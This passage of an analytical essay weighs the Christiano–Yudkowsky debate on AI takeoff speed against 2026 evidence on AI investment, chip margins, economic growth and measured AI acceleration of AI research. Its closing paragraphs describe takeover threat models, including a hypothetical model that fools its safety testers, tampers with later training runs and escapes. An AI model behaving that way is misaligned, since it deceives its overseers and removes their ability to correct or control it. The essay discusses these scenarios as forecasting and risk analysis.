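Cars also differ from software in ways unrelated to the law. A coding assistant can run on a much larger model as soon as its developer has one, because the computing is done in a data centre. A car has to carry its computer and power it from the battery. Another reader estimated that Tesla's chip used 36 watts, or about two-thirds of one per cent of the battery over ten hours of driving. Ten times as much computing on the same kind of chip would use more than 6% of the battery, and a hundred times as much would use about two-thirds of it. A taxi company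 also has to buy cars, find depots and map each city.

Yudkowsky's claim fits the present better than it fits the past decade. Once driverless cars work, where they can operate depends on the law. In February 2026, the month Waymo opened in three more Texas cities, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, withdrew a proposal to allow commercial driverless taxis outside New York City. Waymo was selling rides in Houston, but the same cars could not legally carry paying passengers in Buffalo.

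## Investment, Nvidia and economic growth

Yudkowsky's doubts about regulators also affected his expectations for investment. In September 2021 he said that AI spending would rise fast mainly if AI could earn huge profits that bureaucrats failed to prohibit, as had happened with Bitcoin. Christiano expected AI to become an enormous industry well before it could end human control, and his case for smooth progress depends on the field being crowded by then.

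### Trillions before takeoff

Christiano guessed that the world was spending about $100 billion a year on hardware research and $10 billion on AI research. For the years before takeoff, he said, "I guess I'm betting on something more like trillions?" He described Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, a massive expansion of chip manufacturing, and companies "bidding up prices of inputs crazily". In this scenario, a significant fraction of world output would go into AI research, chips and computing clusters, funded by speculative share prices. Investors would mostly be hoping for future profits, but he thought revenues would probably be in the trillions too.

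Yudkowsky replied that all this, including the trillions in revenue, sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, and he asked for something earlier that they could bet on. Fifteen minutes later he suggested that Christiano's theory should already apply at "mere hundreds of billions" from many competing companies, since it is already hard to pull ahead of rivals at that scale. Christiano agreed that pulling ahead was hard but said it was still possible.

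Yudkowsky then cautioned that there could be "a trillion bucks in what looks like AI R&D" and the system that ends the world could still be "a weird prototype off to one side of that". He pointed to the Wright brothers, whose project was a tiny part of all spending on travelling machines, and to AlphaGo, which a small team built while companies were investing billions in better software. On 20 September, Christiano replied that spending on software in general was irrelevant to Go, in which people had invested extremely little. By Christiano's reasoning, a trillion dollars makes a jump less likely only if it goes into the methods that the dangerous system will use.

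### What the largest companies spend

The best available measure is capital expenditure, spending on long-lasting assets such as buildings and machines. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft was over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 84% of their total for 2024.

| Year | Capital expenditure | Compared with the year before |
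|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $250 billion | |
| 2025 | about $410 billion | 1.6 times |
| 2026 (companies' guidance) | $720–740 billion | 1.8 times |
| 2027 (Bank of America's upper estimate) | $1,163 billion | 1.6 times |

The 2025 figure comes from the Financial Times and the last one from LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Bank of America may have included more companies, so the final ratio is approximate. Even so, spending has grown quickly and evenly, without anything close to the sudden tenfold jump that would have moved Christiano towards Yudkowsky's view.

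Most of this money now goes on chips and data centres, though some is for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business, is another large spender. It plans to invest $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so the four companies' spending comes to about 0.6% of it. That is much less than the "significant fraction" Christiano had in mind. He had also said that if takeoff was fast, investment in AI research would probably still be below 1% of the economy when it began. Despite the record spending, a takeoff in 2026 would therefore have looked more like the fast takeoff he did not expect.

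Companies have bid up the prices of inputs. In February 2026, the market researcher TrendForce forecast that contract prices for DRAM, the main working memory in computers, would nearly double in a single quarter. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, increased its commitments to suppliers from $119 billion in April 2026 to $390 billion by October. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) attributes the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts.

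Electricity has become scarce too. PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, pays power stations to guarantee they will be available. The price in its main auction rose from $29 per megawatt-day for the year beginning in June 2024 to $329 for the year beginning in June 2026. Household bills rose much less, because these payments are only one part of them. Microsoft spent less than planned because other companies delivered computing capacity late.

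Chip factories have expanded more slowly than data centres. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and many others, spent about $30 billion on plant and equipment in 2021 and said in January 2026 that it would spend $52–56 billion that year. Christiano also guessed that steel production would stay flat or fall as industry turned to making computers. Production fell by about 5% between 2021 and 2025, but mostly because China made less steel, so he deserves little credit for the guess.

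The companies can no longer pay for all this out of current earnings. In the third quarter, Google, Meta and Amazon had a combined free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) of minus $45 billion, compared with plus $36 billion a year earlier. Investors reacted to the quarterly reports by cutting almost $900 billion from the largest technology companies' combined market value. Oracle, another big builder of data centres, expects its spending to fall in its 2029 financial year, according to UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026). Christiano's route to trillions therefore depends on lenders and shareholders continuing to expect future profits, as he said it would.

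### Revenue from customers

Anthropic published its finances on 26 October 2026 in an S-1, the prospectus an American company files before selling shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) gives the company's revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Yearly figures in an S-1 must be audited, but half-year figures usually aren't, so the 2026 figure is probably unaudited.

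Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for those six months, but $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge. Investors held notes they could convert into shares, and the company's liability for those notes grew as its valuation rose. Its operating loss was $693 million.

Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was $11.6 billion, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). At that rate, it would earn $46 billion a year. OpenAI has not published accounts, but Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's recurring revenue was near $70 billion a year. Together the two companies earn perhaps $115 billion a year, most of it unaudited, and would need almost nine times as much to reach $1 trillion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as showing that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter.

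Christiano said it would not surprise him if a research effort picked out for its success returned ten times what it cost, but he called it "crazy" for someone to spend $1 billion and then earn $100 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue and operating losses imply total costs of about $17 billion from 2023 to 2025. At its second-quarter rate, it now earns nearly three times that in a year. This is a large return, but well below the tenfold return that Christiano said would not surprise him.

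He also offered to bet that almost all AI profits would come from areas that had been almost as profitable in recent years. So far most of the profit has gone to chipmakers. Nvidia's net income was $65 billion in the quarter to October 2026, about double the figure a year earlier. Anthropic's first operating profit, in the second quarter, was just under $1 billion. Profits that double every year only loosely fit the phrase "almost as profitable", but they grew from profits that already existed.

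Some of the industry's investment returns to the investors as revenue. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and that Google has committed up to $40 billion. Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on computing with each of them. Adding up all the companies' investment and revenue would count some dollars twice, and a loss of confidence in one company would quickly affect the others.

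| What Christiano expected before takeoff | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of billions of dollars a year invested | Met |
| Input prices bid up | Met for memory and, in places, electricity |
| Very high valuations of AI companies | Met: $965 billion for Anthropic in May 2026 |
| A massive expansion of chip manufacturing | Partly met |
| Google spending hundreds of billions on automating AI research | Not met: its whole capital budget is about $200 billion |
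| Trillions invested | Met only as a total over several years |
| Trillions a year in revenue | Not met |

The items that haven't happened are the ones Yudkowsky found hardest to believe. He had allowed for hundreds of billions in investment, so he hasn't lost by his own criteria. But Christiano expected this boom, while Yudkowsky thought law and bureaucracy would probably prevent it, so the evidence moderately favours Christiano.

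The spending also makes Yudkowsky's weird prototype more dangerous if one exists. A small team with a new method can scale it up much faster than was possible in 2021, because the data centres are already there and the same chips will run almost any kind of AI. Heavy investment makes surprises less likely in mainstream research, because a company whose largest training run already uses most of its computers cannot suddenly make it a hundred times bigger.

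### Nvidia's markup

Christiano made a side prediction that failed badly. He told Yudkowsky that Nvidia was selling its processors at ten times their cost because of its lead over competitors, and that the lead would not last. He argued that rivals had had little reason to catch up because Nvidia had sold few chips for anything but games, and that Google had already caught up quickly with its own chips. He expected computing to move away from Nvidia's type of processor and become cheaper as the markup shrank. He also expected Nvidia's share price to fall relative to those of other companies exposed to AI, and suggested TSMC for the comparison. He had made a similar bet with his own money over the previous year and lost, because his semiconductor shares rose 50% while Nvidia's rose 70%.

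Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods, shows how the markup changed. If the margin is *g*, the company sells its goods for 1 ÷ (1 − *g*) times their direct cost, so a tenfold markup would require a 90% margin.

| | Nvidia | TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| Gross margin, autumn 2021 | 65% | 51% |
| Recent gross margin | 75% (quarter to October 2026) | 62% (end of 2025) |
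| Price as a multiple of cost, autumn 2021 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Recent price as a multiple of cost | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Share price, September 2021 to end of 2025 | about 8 times higher | about 2.5 times higher |

Nvidia as a whole never had a tenfold markup, although particular data-centre chips may have come closer. The markup then grew when it should have shrunk. Christiano would have narrowly won a one-year bet, because in the slump of 2022 Nvidia's shares fell by about 40% and TSMC's by about a third. Nvidia's shares then did much better than TSMC's, and TSMC's would have had to do more than three times as well as Nvidia's during 2026 to make up the difference.

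Christiano was right that larger potential profits would attract competitors. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026, up from $2.9 billion in the same quarter of 2021. Anthropic's prospectus allows for up to $114.5 billion of spending with Google, which rents out its own chips, and up to $120.5 billion on computing from Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business. But demand grew so fast that customers bought everything Nvidia and its competitors could make. Nvidia expects its margin to fall to 71–72% next quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). That would still be well above its 2021 level.

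Yudkowsky declined to make a counterprediction, so he gets no credit for this. But he had mentioned TSMC as an example of a company that keeps its advantage even when competitors are ready to invest billions, and Nvidia is now a much larger example. Its persistent lead is evidence against the idea that money quickly removes any advantage. However, the lead has not given Nvidia sole possession of a powerful technology, since any large AI developer in the United States can buy its chips.

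### How long a lead lasts

Leads between AI developers have been much shorter. OpenAI's GPT-5 took first place on Epoch AI's index in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it in November. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind. At the recent rate of progress, the top score on the index rises about four points in three months, roughly half the gap between o1 and the best model without reasoning.

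This fits Christiano's picture of a crowded industry. Public releases may understate the leaders' advantage, though, because companies use their best models internally first. A lead of fixed length also matters more when progress accelerates, so a gap that customers barely notice today could later decide the outcome. In Christiano's example, the first doubling takes twelve months, the next six, then three, and so on. When the leader reached an eightfold improvement, at month 21, a developer three months behind would have a fourfold one. At month 24, the leader would have completed the infinite series of doublings, while the follower would only just have reached eightfold.

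### The growth bet

In February 2022 Christiano offered Yudkowsky a bet on economic growth. He saw a more than 25% chance that the economy would grow by more than 10% a year, after inflation, for four consecutive years before 2045. Both men would have to find the accounting plausible and agree that automation had caused the growth, so a rebound from a pandemic would not count. Yudkowsky would win if the end of the world became too near for four such years to happen first. One sign of this would be the economy growing by 50% in a year after growing by less than 10% the year before. Christiano would give a higher probability for a later deadline, but that would have made it even harder for Yudkowsky to win before the world ended.

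The bet's condition is easier to meet than the doubling test. Four years of 10% growth increase output by 46%, while doubling output in four years requires about 19% growth a year. Christiano could therefore win the bet and still be wrong about slow takeoff. The four years could begin as late as 2041, so nothing that has happened by 2026 can settle the bet.

World growth has so far been ordinary. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund estimated that output had grown by 3.3% in 2025 and forecast the same for 2026. The World Bank's figures were lower, at 2.7% and 2.6%, mainly because it converts currencies at market rates, which gives fast-growing poorer countries less weight.

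AI investment is still too small to change these figures much. The four largest spenders are adding about $320 billion to their capital expenditure in 2026, which is less than 0.3% of world output, and part of that increase only covers higher prices for chips and memory. Raising world growth from 3.3% to 10% would require about $8 trillion of additional output in a single year, eleven times the four companies' combined capital budget.

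Both men would have predicted ordinary growth in 2026. Christiano expected growth to accelerate only once AI was doing a large share of the world's work, and he thought the four-year doubling of world output he predicted would probably not come before 2045. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay on trend until the end, because world GDP is "one of those things that wants to stay on a track". If AI investment kept growing by 70% a year, it would reach about $6 trillion in 2030 and could add nearly two percentage points to world growth that year, provided it did not just replace other investment. The two men's predictions for growth would then start to differ.

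Kokotajlo argued in response to the 2021 debate that growth figures are more informative when combined with an expected arrival date for AI. If AI capable of doubling output in one year arrives at the start of 2030, a slow takeoff would require output to double between the start of 2026 and the end of 2029. With growth of 3.3% in 2026, the other three years would need to average about 25%. Anyone who expects such AI by 2030 should therefore already think a fast takeoff very likely, while someone who expects it in 2045 has learned almost nothing about takeoff speed from growth so far.

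## AI that speeds up AI research

Christiano and Yudkowsky both thought AI would eventually do AI research, but they disagreed about how it would take over the work. Christiano expected a gradual handover, after which progress would run at about twice the human pace, and then faster. He thought anyone could track the handover by measuring how well AI makes further AI progress without human help. Yudkowsky doubted that such a measurement meant much and expected a sudden threshold.

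One reader of the debate illustrated Yudkowsky's view with a locomotive that is missing a part. People can push it at one kilometre an hour, and once somebody fits the part it accelerates to a hundred without ever running steadily at twenty. Another reader replied that the first steam engines worked badly for a long time and were pumping water before any could move its own weight. The first serious measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research came in 2026, most of them from one company, Anthropic.

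### Code, tasks and interns

In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. This figure counts lines of code, and a company can produce many more lines without making faster progress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of this code had become the bottleneck. If writing code once took half of an engineer's time and AI now did it instantly, the engineer would work at most twice as fast, because the rest of the work would take as long as before.

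Anthropic published a broader measure in September, the R&D Automation Index. It rates AI's role in a task from 0 (none) to 5 (everything from finding the problem to deploying the solution). At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the results for August 2026: Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%, but none of the work had reached level 5.

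According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its July 2026 work records, which it sorted into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. Anthropic was therefore relying on its own product to evaluate that product. The list may also over-represent tasks that staff had already learned to hand over by July.

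The rise from 1% to 26% in six months may also overstate how sudden the improvement was, because the figure changes only when a task crosses the line between levels 3 and 4. Many tasks could have been just below that line in February. At least 64% of the work was still at level 3 in August, so another modest improvement could produce another large rise.

OpenAI claimed in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities, and by OpenAI's figures, more than half of its agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention. Ramez Naam thought results on OpenAI's real research tasks had not improved. His view is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's October estimate that the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled since March,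 but OpenAI chose and graded those tasks itself.

In the best independent test of complete research projects, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of only two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. This fits a gradual handover in which AI takes over engineering before it can judge what is worth finding out. It would also fit Yudkowsky's idea of a missing part, if that part turns out to be judgement.

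### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Capabilities must progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI rather than from more computing power or other inputs. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace.

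Anthropic was less certain in a fuller version that it kept private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold already, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

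METR's larger study of Anthropic, published on the same day in November, produced the estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration on the company's capabilities index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR also concluded that progress on well-specified tasks in general had sped up about twofold, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

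*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports estimates of the acceleration from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the scores are analysed, and an estimate of 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Yudkowsky had roughly this difficulty of measuring progress in mind when he asked in 2021 what would go on the vertical axis. An axis now exists, but reasonable ways of using it give very different results.

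It is even harder to tell how much of the acceleration AI caused. In May, Todd thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that the jump in scores with Claude Mythos Preview came largely from a bigger or better initial training run, in which case it might be temporary. METR later said it was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. It very tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

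Outsiders can't check that judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that publishing what was driving the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster.

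If METR's central figures are right, they are close to what Christiano described. At the crossover point, AI adds as much progress as humans do, so progress is twice as fast as it would be with humans alone. If it is 1.9 times as fast, AI's 80% share of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, compared with 1 at the crossover. AI would then be most of the way there while still working mainly as an assistant. This calculation treats human and AI contributions as separate, but people direct nearly all of the AI's work. Still, Yudkowsky had seen no reason for AI to pass through a stage of doing half the research, and Anthropic seems to be in or near such a stage.

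### When doublings get shorter

Progress can double in pace without continuing to accelerate. Researchers have turned the 2021 argument into equations to find out when progress would keep accelerating.

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 starts from "effective compute", the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of all tasks, including improving software and chips. This makes effective compute grow faster, which lets AI do more tasks. Davidson guessed that AI able to do all human work would need about 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do a fifth of it. He estimated that this transition would take three years, which implies that effective compute would double about every twelve weeks.

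Later work at Forethought, a research group in Oxford, examined whether AI progress could keep accelerating through better software alone, with a fixed number of chips. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson focused on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling cumulative research makes software four times as efficient, while if *r* is ½, it takes four times the cumulative research to make software twice as efficient.

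Now suppose AI does all the research. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort arrives twice as fast. But each doubling of efficiency also takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

| *r* | Effort for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before |
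|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 29% shorter |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 11% shorter |
| 1 | 2 times | the same |
| 0.8 | 2.4 times | 19% longer |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times as long |

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below. Yudkowsky's reactor analogy has a similar threshold, and in both cases the effect is small close to it. With *r* at 1.2 and a first doubling of twelve months, five doublings take four years instead of five. Christiano's example, in which every doubling takes half as long as the last, is much more extreme. In this model, that could happen only if improvements never got harder to find or if better software also made each AI researcher smarter.

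Nobody knows *r* well. In a second Forethought paper of 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2. They gave a probability of about 60% that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten years of progress into the same time.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that *r* can also be estimated by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, as long as both grow steadily. It also collects the figures needed for a rough estimate. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. If staff count for a third of research effort and chips for the rest, effort triples each year.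 Published estimates of the yearly improvement in training methods range from 2.5-fold at the largest scale to 10-fold. These give values of *r* from about 0.8 to 2.1, on both sides of the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of this uncertainty by asking how much each gain in AI capabilities raises research productivity. On their calibration, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on Epoch's Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the figure at around 9% since the first coding agents, based on how much faster engineers were reported to work. The best score has been rising by 14 points a year, so a gain of 9% per point makes research a little over three times as productive each year, while 15% would make it about seven times as productive. They think the gain per point has been increasing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining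 acceleration in the near future.

Their estimate is compatible with METR's because Anthropic could have doubled its pace with the help of AI while still needing more chips and staff every year. If the return were below the threshold, the pace would fall again once those inputs stopped growing.

### Experiments need chips

The main objection to a software explosion is that researchers have to test their ideas, and testing uses chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development went into final training runs. Most of the rest went into experiments. A million AI researchers with no more chips than before might spend most of their time waiting for results.

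If this is right, acceleration requires a much higher *r*. Suppose labour and experiments matter equally, so that ten times the labour with the same experiments multiplies research output by the square root of ten, or about 3.2. Doubling software efficiency then multiplies research output by only 1.4, and progress accelerates only if *r* is above 2. At Forethought's middle value of 1.2, each doubling would take 26% more time than the last, instead of 11% less.

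Even this assumes that extra labour always helps somewhat. If every idea needs a fixed amount of computing to test, extra labour soon adds nothing. But better researchers may choose more informative experiments, and more efficient software reduces the computing each experiment needs. Cunningham and colleagues review an attempt to measure how well labour can replace experiments, whose results were inconclusive.

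Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the 2021 debate and now works at METR, applies the same reasoning in reverse in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She asks how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if overall progress has doubled. If software and computing power normally contribute equally, and computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If labour and experiments are equally important to software progress, that takes nine times the labour. After allowing for the easy ideas the company has already used up, she estimates about ten times the labour, with a wide margin of error.

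In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that their best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. This is close to Cotra's figure, but Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Developers in METR's earlier trial had believed that AI made them faster when it had made them slower. Cotra's figure also assumes that AI research accelerates, so it can't be used to confirm the acceleration.

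Chips are only one possible bottleneck. AI is probably better at improving some parts of the training process than others, and Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a "growth spurt" that stops. If training consisted of two processes with equal costs and AI made one of them a hundred times cheaper, the total cost would fall by just under half, and further progress would have to come from the other process. Some parts also have a ceiling. For example, a program that already uses chips at 50% of their capacity can at most double its efficiency.

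The acceleration might also stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities needed to improve algorithms from those useful in the wider economy, and the first could improve much faster while the second improve at the old pace. Reed (2026) similarly argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that general superintelligence need not follow soon after AI research is automated. Progress would then speed up dramatically inside a few companies without a four-year doubling of world output, at least for a while. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop Anthropic's progress within the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about them several times and was not confident.

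### The pace of *AI 2027*

The best-known attempt to put dates on this process is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company whose AI makes its progress on algorithms 50% faster in early 2026, three times as fast in January 2027 and four times as fast that March. By September 2027 the company makes a year's worth of progress every week. Progress is continuous throughout, but so fast that governments barely respond.

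In early 2026, the group behind the scenario graded its predictions for 2025. It found that measured progress had run at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace, although most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, an event predicted for a year after publication would take about eighteen months.

Mowshowitz considers METR's result several months ahead of the scenario. The figures are not directly comparable, because the scenario's multipliers apply only to algorithmic progress, while METR estimated overall progress. By Cotra's reasoning, doubling the speed of overall progress corresponds to algorithms improving about two and a half to three times as fast. The scenario reached three times in January 2027, so a doubling in October 2026 would be a few months early. But METR also considered an overall speedup of 1.3 times plausible, which would mean algorithms improving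 only about one and a half times as fast. The scenario reached that level in early 2026, so progress would be more than half a year behind it.

Other forecasters had expected less. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 for 2026. Anthropic's published estimates had been rising, from at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 for a smaller model a few weeks later. As with the Olympiad, people were surprised by how early the speed-up came, but the measurements do not show it happening all at once.

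### What to look for next

The strongest evidence for Christiano's view would be if the pace of AI research rose to three and then four times its old rate, with some months at each stage, and several companies went through those stages at about the same time. Anthropic's index should then show a few tasks reaching full autonomy first, followed by more. It would be evidence for Yudkowsky's view if progress stayed near its present rate, with people still directing the work, until one system took over all of it and the rate rose twentyfold within weeks. The evidence for his view would be even stronger if a small project overtook the big companies with a method they had neglected.

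The acceleration could also fade while AI models continued to improve. That would suggest that software progress can't sustain itself, either because *r* is too low or because progress depends too heavily on experiments. It would be evidence against the faster-than-exponential growth that Christiano expected, but it wouldn't show that a sudden threshold lies ahead.

Outsiders may find it difficult to tell these cases apart. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out, and that the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

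A repeat of METR's study in the summer of 2027 may make it possible to test Christiano's figures. If Anthropic really was working at twice the old human pace in October 2026, his figures imply that it would double the efficiency of its AI in the next six months and again in the three months after that. The study would then find a pace several times higher than today's. If the acceleration faded instead, the study would find at most twice the old human pace. It would be a poor test of Yudkowsky's view, because he never said what the last months before the threshold should look like.

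## How the participants changed their minds

Between 2021 and 2026, most people in the debate came to expect powerful AI sooner. Fewer changed their minds about how abruptly it would arrive, though Christiano reportedly moved towards expecting a fast takeoff.

### Christiano

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect that building powerful AI will kill everyone. Christiano replied later that month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that AI had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that catastrophically risky systems might exist soon without any consensus that they were dangerous. He also thought that once AI had a large impact, such as automating a significant fraction of knowledge work, the world was more likely to become unrecognisable within years than decades, with a real chance of it happening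 within months.

They disagreed about what would come first. Christiano expected that before an AI could defeat humanity with nanotechnology, other systems would have either killed people in more boring ways or radically advanced human research. He didn't think there was a crucial threshold at which an AI becomes smart enough to improve itself.

His timelines had shortened too. In February 2022 he gave transformative AI by 2040 a 25% chance and said that Olympiad gold would raise this to about 40%. In the discussion under his June essay, he already gave a "singularity" by 2040 about a 40% chance. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same figure in October 2023, along with 15% by 2030. These forecasts were not of identical events, but he seems to have made most of the increase he had tied to Olympiad gold before any AI had won a medal. The main reason was probably the success of language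 models. In 2023 he said his probability that scaling up deep learning would soon lead to transformation had risen from 25% to 50%.

In April 2023, he also published estimates of the danger, including a 22% chance of an AI takeover. These estimates don't depend on any one takeoff speed.

His view of the shape of takeoff changed little at first. Astral Codex Ten reported in 2022 that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. The following year he proposed a way to score the competing predictions before takeoff happens. He expected general AI systems to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. People who expect a fast takeoff predict less revenue than that but don't say how much less, so he spread their prediction evenly over the six tenfold steps from $10 million to $10 trillion. Each step that revenue climbs without a takeoff rules out a sixth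 of that prediction.

| Yearly revenue of general AI | Share of the prediction used up | Evidence for slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (his guess for 2023) | 1/3 | 1.5 to 1 |
| $100 billion | 2/3 | 3 to 1 |
| $1 trillion | 5/6 | 6 to 1 |

OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn a little over $100 billion a year. Evidence favoring a slow takeoff by 3 to 1 would have raised Christiano's original probability of one from 70% to about 88% if nothing else had changed.

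Christiano's confidence in slow takeoff has apparently fallen. In 2026, a commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a LessWrong review of Yudkowsky's list, wrote that he had talked to Christiano a few days earlier and that Christiano now gave slow takeoff, as Christiano defines it, only a 40% chance. This account is second-hand and gives no reasons. If it is accurate, his view has shifted further than the change he announced before the Olympiad, which would have left him considering the two kinds of takeoff equally likely.

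Shorter timelines are a likely explanation. If AI takes over AI research within a few years, world output may not have time to double over four years, however smoothly AI improves. Ryan Greenblatt argued similarly in 2024 that, if timelines were short and software alone drove progress, he did not expect the world economy to grow even 25% a year before AI was far beyond human level. Christiano could therefore now expect a "fast" takeoff without accepting Yudkowsky's view that capabilities would jump.

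### Yudkowsky and Soares

Two weeks after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Yudkowsky told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it was a bit smarter than he had thought this technology would scale to. This was a concession on whether GPT-3's successors would need a large architectural innovation, a question he and Christiano had failed to turn into a bet. He has long been reluctant to give dates for powerful AI, so it is hard to say how far his timelines moved.

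Yudkowsky conceded less about his earlier debates, though in November 2021 he put Christiano in a "distinct and more clueful class" than those who had gone along with Hanson. In 2023, Christiano complained that Yudkowsky would not acknowledge growing AI revenue as evidence for slow takeoff. One reader agreed and wrote that Christiano had correctly predicted that narrow AI would noticeably change the world first, and that Yudkowsky had moved towards this view over ten years without admitting it.

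In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They still thought a rapid takeoff likely, but their main argument is that engineers can learn from their mistakes only until an AI is able to kill everyone, after which their methods have to work the first time. An AI can reach that point through gradual improvement, so the argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump, and they take the same position in the book's online supplement. In the book's central story, an AI defeats humanity even though it puts off building a smarter successor because it doesn't know how to make the successor share its goals.

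This was a change of emphasis from *AGI Ruin*, which had predicted fast gains in capability that would break many safety measures at once. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* points out that no such gain had occurred four years later. Another commenter on the review explained how the danger could still be sudden. Suppose an AI's capability starts at −50, rises by one point a month, and becomes dangerous only above zero. For four years, every safety test is reassuring. Then a model only slightly more capable than the last fools its testers, tampers with later training runs and escapes.

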